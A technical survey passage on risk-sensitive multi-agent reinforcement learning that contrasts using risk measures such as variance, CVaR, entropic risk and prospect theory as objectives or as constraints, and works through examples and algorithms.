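# Explicit and implicit risk measures in multi-agent reinforcement learning: changing the objective or constraining it

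## Returns, games and the two ways to bring in risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent's standard aim is to find the behaviour with the highest expected, or average, reward, regardless of how widely the outcomes vary. A strategy that usually does well but occasionally ends in ruin can have a higher average than a steadier one, yet many investors would still choose the steadier one. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning studies agents that take this variation into account.

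A designer can make an agent sensitive to risk in two ways. The first, which the literature calls explicit risk, is to have the agent maximise a risk measure instead of expected reward. A risk measure is a function that turns the whole distribution of outcomes into one number. The second, called implicit risk, is to keep expected reward as the objective and add a constraint on risk. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) illustrates the constrained form with a commuter who has an early meeting and might minimise expected travel time on condition that the trip takes less than an hour at least 99% of the time. Under the explicit approach, the same commuter could instead minimise a function of travel time that gives long delays more weight than the average does.

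### The return and the game

Suppose agent $i$ receives a reward $r^i_t$ at each time step $t$. Its return is the discounted sum of these rewards over one run,

$$R^i = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^i_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is a random quantity. An agent that follows the same rule in two runs will generally collect two different returns, because the environment is random, because the agent may itself randomise, and because the other agents may do so too. Some work uses the long-run average reward per step in place of the discounted sum, and the difference matters for variance, as will appear below.

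The usual model for several agents is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and Michael Littman made the framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning in 1994. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule and a reward function for each agent. At each step, all agents observe the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action determine each agent's reward and, through the transition rule, the probabilities of the next state.

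A policy $\pi^i$ assigns to every state a probability distribution over agent $i$'s actions. Learning algorithms usually describe the policy by a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and improve the policy by adjusting $\theta$. With $\pi^{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else, the ordinary objective of agent $i$ is its expected return,

$$J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) = \mathbb{E}[R^i] .$$

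The second argument is what separates a game from a single-agent problem. No agent can maximise $J^i$ in isolation, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium: a set of policies $\pi_*$ such that, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi^i$,

$$J^i(\pi^i_*, \pi^{-i}_*) \ge J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_*) .$$

No agent gains by changing its own policy alone. (Ghaemi and colleagues word the condition more loosely, and count only gains that leave the other agents no worse off. That rider belongs to Pareto optimality, the usual standard for cooperating agents, under which nobody can do better without somebody doing worse.)

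Any risk measure applied to agent $i$'s return $R^i$ depends on the other agents' policies as well as agent $i$'s own. If a rival starts to randomise, $R^i$ may become more volatile even though agent $i$'s policy has not changed.

### Objective or constraint

With a single agent, or with the other agents' policies held fixed, the two formulations are short enough to set side by side. Under explicit risk the agent solves

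$$\max_\theta \; G(\theta),$$

and under implicit risk it solves

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\theta) \le \kappa .$$

Here $G$ is the risk measure and $\kappa$ is the risk limit.

A larger $G$ is better in the first problem but worse in the second. Since lower variance is preferred, variance enters an objective only with a minus sign, typically as expected return minus a weight times the variance. Conversely, a measure for which higher values are better enters a constraint with its sign reversed. For example, "the average of the worst outcomes must be at least −3" becomes "minus that average must be at most 3".

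Papers also differ in whether they use costs or rewards, which makes their formulas easy to misread. Prashanth and Fu minimise costs, so large values are bad and risk lies in the upper tail. Ghaemi and colleagues maximise rewards in their objectives but keep several definitions in cost form. Their formula for conditional value at risk therefore averages the best outcomes if it is applied literally to a return. In all the formulas below, $R$ is a return, so higher values are better and risk lies in the lower tail.

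The choice of measure can change which action an agent takes. For example, an agent must choose one of two actions without randomising between them. The safe action returns 5 for certain. The risky action returns 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The risky action has the higher mean, $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it. Its variance is $100 - 36 = 64$. An agent that maximises expected return under a variance limit of $\kappa = 50$ must therefore take the safe action, but with a limit of 64 or more it takes the risky one.

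### The measures

The oldest measure of scatter is the variance of return,

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2 .$$

Maximizing expected return with a cap on variance is the portfolio problem for which Harry Markowitz shared the 1990 Nobel Prize in economics. Prashanth and Fu note the familiar defect that variance penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes just as it does bad ones.

When the agent maximises average reward per step, the variance of that average can miss the volatility altogether. Prashanth and Fu compare a stream of zeros with the stream 100, −100, 100, −100 and so on. Both have a long-run average of zero, and in both the average itself has zero variance. Per-period variance separates them, because it measures how far each step's reward lies from the long-run average $J$:

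$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{(r_0 - J)^2 + (r_1 - J)^2 + \dots + (r_{n-1} - J)^2}{n} \right] .$$

It is 0 for the first stream and 10,000 for the second. An agent that took the risky action again at every step would have a per-period variance of 64, even though its average reward would settle at 6.

Other measures look only at the bad end of the distribution. A chance constraint limits the probability that the return falls to some threshold $c$ or below:

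$$\mathbb{P}(R \le c) \le \kappa .$$

With $c = 0$, the risky action passes if the agent tolerates a 20% chance of not coming out ahead, and otherwise fails. Value at risk turns the same information round. It fixes a probability $\alpha$ and reports the corresponding quantile of the return,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \inf\{ z : \mathbb{P}(R \le z) \ge \alpha \} .$$

The value at risk of the risky action is −10 at any level up to $\alpha = 0.2$ and 10 above that. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it therefore ignores the possible loss and ranks the risky action above the safe one. It also does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the quantile are, so at this level it would be the same for a loss of 10,000 as for a loss of 10.

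Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging over the tail. It is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For continuous distributions it equals $\mathbb{E}[R \mid R \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)]$, which is the textbook formula with its sign turned. For lumpy distributions like the gamble that formula goes wrong, since at $\alpha = 0.5$ it averages over every outcome and gives 6. The version that always works comes from an optimisation problem that Rockafellar and Uryasev found in 2000 and that Prashanth and Fu use to estimate CVaR from samples. In terms of returns it reads

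$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_\xi \left\{ \xi - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\xi - R,\, 0)\big] \right\} .$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the maximum for the risky action is at $\xi = 10$ and equals $10 - 2 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 2$. Averaging the worst half of the outcomes directly gives the same value. That half consists of the 0.2 probability of losing 10 and a 0.3 probability of winning 10, so its average is $(-2 + 3)/0.5 = 2$. At $\alpha = 1$ the worst fraction includes every outcome, so CVaR equals the mean.

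CVaR is also coherent, a property that Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999 and that value at risk lacks. For a measure $\rho$ on which higher values are better, coherence comes to four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if $X \le Y$ in every case, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$.
- Superadditivity: $\rho(X + Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$, so that pooling two risks never makes them look worse.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(cX) = c\,\rho(X)$ for $c \ge 0$.
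- Translation invariance: $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$ for a constant $c$.

(For costs, the second inequality is reversed and is called sub-additivity.) Value at risk violates the second condition, as two independent copies of the gamble show. At $\alpha = 0.3$, each copy has a value at risk of 10. Their sum is zero or less with probability 0.36, so the value at risk of the pair is 0, which is less than the two separate values combined, 20. Variance violates homogeneity, because doubling every reward quadruples it.

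Coherence has a useful consequence. Every coherent measure equals a worst-case expectation,

$$\rho(R) = \inf_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}[Q R],$$

where $Q$ reweights the probabilities of the outcomes and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of reweightings allowed. For CVaR, $Q$ must average 1 and lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ an imagined adversary may at most double the probability of any outcome. It raises the chance of the loss from 0.2 to 0.4, and the expected return drops to $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, the same number as before.

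Entropic risk takes a different route and passes the entire return through an exponential:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(R) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[ e^{-\beta R} \right], \qquad \beta > 0 .$$

Low returns make the exponential large, so they dominate the expectation. The risk weight $\beta$ sets how strongly. A series expansion, which Prashanth and Fu carry out for costs, gives

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(R) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{2} \mathrm{Var}[R] + O(\beta^2),$$

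so for small $\beta$ the measure is close to mean minus weighted variance. With $\beta = 0.01$ the risky action scores 5.67, against 5.68 by the approximation. With $\beta = 0.1$ it scores 1.77 and the approximation, at 2.8, is no longer much good. The logarithm and the factor in front can look like decoration, and in their formula for discounted returns Ghaemi and colleagues leave both out. But if the exponent has the risk-averse sign and the factor is missing, an agent that maximises the remaining expression will seek low returns.

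The last measure comes from psychology. Cumulative prospect theory, or CPT, is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's model of how people judge gambles. It treats gains and losses separately, with a utility function $u$ and a probability-weighting function $w$ for each:

$$\mathrm{CPT}(R) = \int_0^\infty w^+\big(\mathbb{P}(u^+(R) > z)\big)\, dz - \int_0^\infty w^-\big(\mathbb{P}(u^-(R) > z)\big)\, dz .$$

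The weighting functions inflate small probabilities and deflate large ones, and the utilities make a loss hurt more than an equal gain pleases. With straight-line utilities and no weighting, the formula gives back the expected return. One set of curves that Ghaemi and colleagues plot has $u^+(x) = x^{0.65}$ for gains, 2.6 times the same curve for losses, and

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\left(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}} .$$

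Under these curves, the 0.8 chance of winning counts as about 0.67 and the 0.2 chance of losing as about 0.26. The gain and the loss then cancel almost exactly, so a gamble with a mean of 6 is worth about zero. CPT is not coherent in general because it violates translation invariance.

| Measure | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 6 |
| Variance of return | 0 | 64 |
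| Probability of a return of 0 or less | 0 | 0.2 |
| Value at risk, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 5 | 10 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 5 | 2 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 5 | −10 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.01$ | 5 | 5.67 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.1$ | 5 | 1.77 |
| CPT value (in units of utility) | 2.85 | 0.00 |

Any measure in the table could serve as an objective, given the right sign, or as a constraint. The mathematics of CVaR, for example, does not determine whether an agent should maximise it or keep it above a floor.

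### Where the labels come from

The terms "explicit" and "implicit" come from the monograph by Prashanth and Fu, who write that risk measures can enter "explicitly in the objective function or implicitly as a constraint". The terms describe how a designer uses a measure. The monograph's chapter on constraints covers variance, CVaR and chance constraints, and its chapter on objectives covers exponential cost (the cost form of entropic risk), CPT and coherent measures. This division is one of convenience. Prashanth and Fu argue that CPT suits an objective because it takes in the entire distribution, while variance, CVaR and chance constraints make natural limits. But CVaR is also a worked example in the chapter on objectives, because it is coherent. An earlier version of the survey, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018), treated CPT as one of four cases of the constrained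 problem.

In June 2024, Ghaemi and colleagues applied the terms to games in what they describe as the first review of risk sensitivity in Markov games and multi-agent reinforcement learning. They changed the adverbs to adjectives and used them to classify the measures themselves. Exponential reward, coherent risk and CPT are "explicit risk measures", and variance, CVaR and chance constraints are "implicit" ones.

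The reviewers searched the Scopus database on 24 May 2024 and found 129 documents. Of these, 124 were journal articles or conference papers in English, and a search by hand added two more. The reviewers read all 126 in full and excluded 67, many because they used a two-player game only to solve a single-agent control problem. Of the remaining 59 studies, the review discusses 33 under exponential reward or cost, 15 under CVaR, 4 under CPT, 3 under coherent risk, 2 under variance and 2 under chance constraints.

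On the review's own labels that makes 40 explicit studies and 19 implicit ones, but the ratio is a poor guide to what researchers actually do. The search terms included "exponential cost" and "conditional value-at-risk" and did not include "variance", "constrained" or "safe", so work on constrained games had less chance of turning up. The filing is also unreliable, because it goes by measure. Several of the studies under CVaR, and so under implicit risk, contain no risk limit in the review's own descriptions:

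- RMIX, a method for cooperating teams, learns the distribution of each agent's return and optimises policies for CVaR.
- Wang and colleagues study competing agents that each minimise the CVaR of their costs.
- Li and colleagues model a defender of a supply network who minimises the CVaR of the cost of attacks.

All three are explicit risk measures by the review's own definition. Meanwhile, RiskQ, another team method whose family of risk measures includes CVaR, is grouped with CPT as explicit. One of the two studies listed under variance builds mean-variance preferences into the agents' optimisation problem, and only the other caps variance.

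Ghaemi and colleagues partly recognize the difficulty. After defining CVaR as implicit, they add that it "can also be considered an explicit measure" because it is coherent. The conclusion is right, but the reason does not support it, since coherence is a property of a function and a coherent function can also appear in a constraint. A month earlier, the same lead author had classified CVaR as explicit without comment. *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2024), a short paper for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, lists it among the explicit risks, and variance and chance constraints among the implicit ones.

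The labels "explicit" and "implicit" apply only to how a risk measure is used, so the same measure, such as CVaR, can be either. Risk is explicit when the agent optimises a risk measure instead of expected return, and implicit when the agent optimises expected return subject to a constraint that includes the risk measure.

The word "explicit" in a paper does not reliably show whether the risk measure is in the objective or in a constraint. In the abstract of the 2018 version, Prashanth and Fu use "an explicit risk constraint" for the constrained form, which their later monograph calls implicit. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) likewise describes constrained reinforcement learning as a way to address safety "explicitly". Both use the word in its everyday sense, to mean that the limit is written down. To know which problem a paper solves, a reader has to check where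 the risk measure appears in the formulas.

Ghaemi and colleagues remark that methods such as Lagrange multipliers, which add to the objective a penalty for breaking a constraint, can turn an implicit risk into an explicit one, and that this is usually done in practice. If the conversion always worked, choosing between an objective and a constraint would be a matter of preference. The review makes the remark in one sentence, without proof, and applies it to games in which each agent may have its own constraint and penalty. Showing that the conversion works for a single agent would not settle whether it works in these games, where one agent's risk depends on what the others choose.

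## Putting a risk measure in place of expected return

An agent that maximises expected return can choose its actions one state at a time, because averages combine simply. The average over a whole run is the weighted average of the averages that follow each possible first step. The Bellman equation puts this in symbols. If $V(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, then

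$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\} .$$

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate some version of this equation from samples. When a risk measure replaces the expectation, the agent needs a different equation. Entropic risk has one that is nearly as simple, but CVaR has one only if the agent keeps track of the rewards it has already collected. We first assume that the other agents' policies stay fixed, so a single agent can treat them as part of its environment.

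### Entropic risk

The link between entropic risk and variance comes from expanding the exponential for a small risk weight $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big] = 1 - \beta\, \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \dots$$

Since $\log(1+x) = x - x^2/2 + \dots$, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2\big) + O(\beta^3),$$

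and dividing by $-\beta$ gives the mean-variance approximation from the previous section. The next term is $\beta^2/6$ times the third central moment, which is negative when the distribution has a long lower tail.

Take the earlier choice between a safe 5 and a risky action that returns 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The agent is indifferent when

$$0.8\, e^{-10\beta} + 0.2\, e^{10\beta} = e^{-5\beta} .$$

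With $x = e^{5\beta}$, this becomes $x^4 - 5x + 4 = 0$. One root is $x = 1$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0$. The only other positive root is $x \approx 1.151$, so the agent switches from the risky action to the safe one at $\beta \approx 0.028$. The mean-variance approximation puts the switch at $6 - 32\beta = 5$, or $\beta = 1/32 \approx 0.031$. This estimate is too high because the approximation ignores the gamble's negative skew. The third central moment is −768, and adding the corresponding term brings the estimate down to 0.028.

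The approximation is also the harder of the two to optimise. Prashanth and Fu cite a proof that finding the best mean-variance policy is NP-hard even when the agent knows the transition probabilities. Entropic risk avoids this because the exponential of a sum is a product. Consider a run of $T$ steps without discounting, and let $U_t(s)$ be the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta(r_t + \dots + r_T)}]$ that the agent can achieve from state $s$ at time $t$. Then

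$$U_t(s) = \min_a \; e^{-\beta r(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U_{t+1}(s'), \qquad U_{T+1} = 1 .$$

This is the multiplicative Bellman equation, which goes back to Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1972. The agent starts at the last step and works backwards, as it would for expected return, but each reward now multiplies what follows instead of adding to it. Rewards from before time $t$ would contribute only a common factor, which cannot change the ranking of the actions. So, as *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out, some policy is optimal for every later subproblem as well as for the whole. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) writes the same recursion in logarithmic form as groundwork for teams whose members see only part of the state. (A positive weight there means seeking risk,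 the opposite of the convention here.)

In a Markov game, agent $i$ also has to average over the other agents' actions:

$$U^i_t(s) = \min_{a^i} \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\, e^{-\beta r^i(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U^i_{t+1}(s') .$$

An agent that maximises expected return needs only its average reward over the others' actions. Here the agent takes the exponential before averaging, so a rival whose random choices swing agent $i$'s reward between 10 and −10 is worse for agent $i$ than a rival who leaves it with a steady reward of the same mean.

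Discounting spoils the recursion. If $R'$ is the return from the next step onwards, the definition of entropic risk gives

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(r + \gamma R') = r + \gamma\, \mathrm{Ent}_{\gamma\beta}(R') .$$

The risk weight shrinks from $\beta$ to $\gamma\beta$ after one step, then to $\gamma^2\beta$, and so on. With $\beta = 0.03$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent refuses the risky action today but plans to accept the same action tomorrow, when its risk weight will be 0.027. If it recalculates tomorrow with its original weight, it will refuse again.

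*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this discounted problem has no obvious optimality equation, and adopts a different objective that applies entropic risk afresh at each step with the weight held constant:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta V(s')} \Big\} .$$

*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses the same form for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. For this objective, a single policy that never changes over time is optimal from every state. Without discounting, the two objectives coincide, but this is a peculiarity of entropic risk, and for CVaR they differ even in a two-step problem.

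### CVaR and the running target

Suppose the agent first receives 10 or 0 on a fair coin flip, then chooses between the safe and the risky action. There is no discounting, and $\alpha = 0.5$, so CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes. For each of the agent's four possible plans, the table gives the CVaR of the total return and the score from applying CVaR first to the second step and then to the coin flip.

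| Plan | CVaR of total return | CVaR applied at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 |
| Risky only after the coin pays 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Risky only after the coin pays 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Always risky | 4 | 2 |

The CVaR of the total return is highest when the agent takes the risk only after a bad start. The runs that began with 10 then all end at 15, and the worst half of outcomes is exactly the runs that began with 0. CVaR is the plain average over those runs, and the risky action has the higher average, 6 against 5. After a good start, the agent plays safe because a loss would put the run in the worst half.

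The ordinary Bellman equation fails here because the best action depends on the result of the coin toss, even though the toss doesn't affect which actions are available next or what rewards they bring. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot score more than 5, even if it randomises.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott repaired the equation in 2011 by adding a number to the state. Recall that CVaR is the maximum over $\xi$ of $\xi - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(\xi - R, 0)]$. For a fixed $\xi$, the agent has only to minimise its expected shortfall below the target $\xi$. To do so it must know how much of the target remains, so it starts with $y_0 = \xi$ and updates

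$$y_{t+1} = \frac{y_t - r_t}{\gamma} .$$

The smallest expected shortfall $W(s,y)$ then satisfies a Bellman equation on pairs of state and target:

$$W(s,y) = \min_a \; \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; W\Big(s',\, \frac{y - r(s,a)}{\gamma}\Big) .$$

An outer search picks the starting target, and in the example the optimal one is 10. If the coin pays 10, the remaining target is 0. The safe action cannot miss it and the risky action misses by 2 on average, so the agent plays safe. If the coin pays 0, the target is still 10. The safe action then falls short by 5 and the risky one by only $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average, so the agent takes the risk. Its CVaR is $10 - 2 \times (0.5 \times 4) = 6$.

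*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) places entropic risk and CVaR in one family of measures, in which the agent sets aside an amount $\eta$ and applies a utility function to the remainder $R - \eta$. For entropic risk the utility function is exponential, so past rewards factor out, while for CVaR it has a kink at $R = \eta$, and past rewards determine which side of the kink the agent is on.

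The 2011 equation is awkward to learn from. The agent receives no signal until the run ends, when it finds out whether it has missed the target. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, also show that repeated application of the equation leads to the right answer only within a narrow class of unbounded functions. Among bounded functions its only solution is zero everywhere, which says nothing about which action to take. Their remedy is to pay the agent at every step for the amount by which the reward reduces the shortfall,

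$$\tilde r = \max(y, 0) - \max(y - r,\, 0) .$$

With a target of 10, the safe action earns 5 under this scheme and the risky one earns $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$. With a target of 0, the safe action earns 0 and the risky one earns −2. The discounted sum of these rewards equals the starting target (or zero, if the target is negative) minus the final shortfall, so the best policy is unchanged. But the new equation converges from any bounded starting guess.

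Since the target is a continuous quantity, Muni and colleagues round it to a grid of values. Their bound on the resulting loss of CVaR is proportional to the grid spacing and to $1/\alpha$, so guarding against rarer disasters requires a finer grid. Because the target moves by a known rule, one observed transition can update the estimates for every target at once, and a single training run covers all risk levels. In their test, a robot crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. With 5,000 target levels, the agent switched from a shorter corridor to a longer, safer route as $\alpha$ fell, at about 0.5 to 0.6. The experiments used tables of values rather than neural networks, and had only one agent.

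An agent that follows a running target acts differently in the same state depending on the reward it has received so far. In a multi-agent setting, its rivals therefore cannot predict its behaviour unless they track its rewards as well as the state.

### Once for the whole run, or afresh at every step

The last column of the table describes an agent that applies CVaR at every step. After either coin result, it values the safe action at 5 and the risky one at 2, so it always chooses the safe action. (The tie at 5 between two of the plans disappears once the coin has given a reward of 10 and the agent compares 15 with 12.) Both agents have a CVaR objective with the same $\alpha$, but they choose differently after a bad coin result.

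The step-by-step agent gains consistency over time, meaning that the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. The total-return agent lacks this. Once the coin has paid 0, an agent that recomputes the CVaR of what remains, again with $\alpha = 0.5$, will drop its plan and play safe. It must either commit to the original target or accept that it will later change its plan. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) similarly notes that step-by-step measures are consistent over time and have natural Bellman equations, while total-return measures are often easier to interpret.

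The loss of interpretability can be severe. Suppose ten fair coins, tossed one after another, each pay 1 or 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the CVaR of the total return is the average of the worst half of totals, about 3.8. If CVaR is applied at each toss instead, every coin counts as 0 and the score is 0, a total that occurs on average once in 1,024 runs. A designer who chose $\alpha = 0.5$ to plan for the worst half of runs would get an agent that plans for a far rarer outcome, and the gap widens as runs get longer. Muni and colleagues give this tendency to excessive caution as a reason to prefer applying the risk measure to the total return.

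Total-return CVaR also has a drawback, because it ignores all returns above the tail. If the first coin had paid 20 instead of 10, the return would be at least 10 whichever action followed, so both actions would give the same CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) shows that several policies can have the best CVaR, and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the highest expected return.

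A third object sometimes goes by the same name. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of the cost of a single period once the system has settled. This measure resembles the per-period variance of the previous section. It suits an operator who cares how bad the bad days are, but it cannot distinguish scattered bad days from a run of them. Their method updates a quantile, a table of action values and a policy together along one trajectory. They prove that the policy converges to a local optimum, provided it comes close enough to one late enough in learning.

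### Learning the tail from samples

A learning system often has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the return. An ordinary critic learns only the mean return, while a distributional critic learns the whole distribution, usually as a list of quantiles. To learn the quantile at level $\tau$, the distributional critic raises its estimate by a small step times $\tau$ when a sampled return is above the estimate, and lowers it by the same step times $1 - \tau$ when the sample is below. The estimate stops drifting when a fraction $\tau$ of the samples lies below it.

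The tail estimate is then an average of the lowest quantiles,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\, du ,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile at level $u$. A critic with ten quantiles would place two of them at −10 and eight at 10 for the risky action, and the five lowest average 2, as they should. Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues (2024), in *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use such critics for drones that gather data from sensors. The agents learn from recorded data, either independently or jointly. In simulation both versions avoided risky flight paths and had better worst cases than the baselines, and joint training needed less data. (RMIX and RiskQ, which return later, also build on distributional critics.)

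An agent that always takes the action with the highest CVaR according to its critic can miss the plan with the best overall CVaR, even when the critic's tail estimates are accurate, because those estimates leave out what the agent has already earned. In the coin example, after the coin pays 0, the critic correctly estimates 5 for the safe action and 2 for the risky one, so the agent chooses the safe action and misses the plan worth 6. The rule doesn't reliably find the best step-by-step policy either. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik in which it reaches neither optimum. In the experiments of *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the rule produced a noisy policy that did worse than a method with no distributional critic, and a corrected version only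 matched that method. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) accounts for past rewards by combining return distributions with a running target, and proves approximation guarantees for CVaR.

The method without a distributional critic is the CVaR policy gradient. The agent completes $N$ runs, finds the empirical $\alpha$-quantile $\hat q$ of their returns $R_1, \dots, R_N$, and adjusts its policy parameters using only the runs at or below it:

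$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{j:\, R_j \le \hat q} (R_j - \hat q) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{j,t} \mid s_{j,t}) .$$

With 20 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula uses only two runs and leaves out the other 18. Those 18 include all the best runs, so the agent may find a good strategy and learn nothing from it.

Worse, if the tail runs all have the same return, then $R_j = \hat q$ for each of them and the gradient is zero. An agent that takes the risky action more than half the time loses 10 in more than 10% of runs. Every run in its tail at $\alpha = 0.1$ then returns −10, so the gradient does not move the agent toward the safe action, even though that action would be better.

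Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, address this waste of samples. CVaR is the average of the value at risk over all levels from 0 to $\alpha$. Value at risk, unlike CVaR, has a Bellman equation that can use every sample, so they mix the usual gradient with one from a quantile critic. They tested the method in a maze where the shortest path crosses a cell with a very noisy reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 runs per update, the plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the mixed method quickly learned to take the longer, safe path. In a lunar-landing task with noisy rewards on the right half of the ground, only the mixed method came close to always landing on the left.

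Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile part converges from an arbitrary start. They also limit policies to those that depend only on the current state, which would exclude the best plan in the coin example. As of 2026, a designer who wants to optimize the CVaR of total return can therefore either find the right optimum on a grid of targets or learn efficiently with neural networks over a narrower set of policies. Both methods are for a single agent.

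### A multi-agent algorithm with prospect-theory objectives

The AAMAS paper by Ghaemi and colleagues puts an explicit risk measure into a game with several learners. Each agent maximises a CPT value, which overweights small probabilities and counts losses more heavily than gains. The agents interact on a network, and agent $i$'s reward depends on the state, its own action, and a weighted sum $\sigma^i$ of its neighbours' actions. The agent can observe $\sigma^i$ without knowing the neighbours' policies or rewards.

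Ghaemi and colleagues apply CPT at every step, because the total-return version has no Bellman equation and suits only runs of finite length:

$$V^i(s) = \mathrm{CPT}\big[\, R^i(s, a^i, \sigma^i) + \gamma V^i(s') \,\big] .$$

In this equation, $R^i$ is the reward for one step, and the randomness comes from the agent's own policy, the neighbours' actions and the next state. The value is harder to interpret than step-by-step CVaR because each step adds a reward to a quantity already measured in utility. With the curves from the previous section, a sure reward of 5 is worth 2.85 if it comes immediately, but 1.97 if a step with no reward comes first, even without discounting.

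The algorithm is an actor-critic method that every agent runs for itself. At each time step:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy, observes the reward, the next state and $\sigma^i$, and stores them in a dictionary of experience.
2. It draws $n$ samples of what could follow the current state, from the dictionary if that holds enough cases and otherwise from a simulator. For each it computes $X = r + \gamma V^i(s')$.
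3. It sorts the samples from lowest to highest and estimates the CPT value as

$$\hat V = \sum_{j=1}^n u^+(X_j)\Big[w^+\Big(\tfrac{n+1-j}{n}\Big) - w^+\Big(\tfrac{n-j}{n}\Big)\Big] - \sum_{j=1}^n u^-(X_j)\Big[w^-\Big(\tfrac{j}{n}\Big) - w^-\Big(\tfrac{j-1}{n}\Big)\Big] ,$$

   where $u^+$ is zero for losses and $u^-$ is zero for gains.
4. The critic moves its stored value for the current state a small step towards $\hat V$.
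5. The actor moves the policy parameters a smaller step in the direction that raises the CPT value of the starting state.

The brackets in step 3 introduce the distortion. If ten samples of the risky action contain two losses, the worst sample gets a weight of 0.17 and the second worst 0.09, whereas an ordinary average would give each sample 0.1.

For step 5, let $p$ be the probability of one combination of own action, neighbours' actions and next state, and let $\phi(p)$ be the weight CPT gives it. The gradient is proportional to

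$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\Big[ \sum \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial p}\; P(\sigma^i \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla \pi^i(a^i \mid s)\; u\big(R^i + \gamma V^i(s')\big) \Big] ,$$

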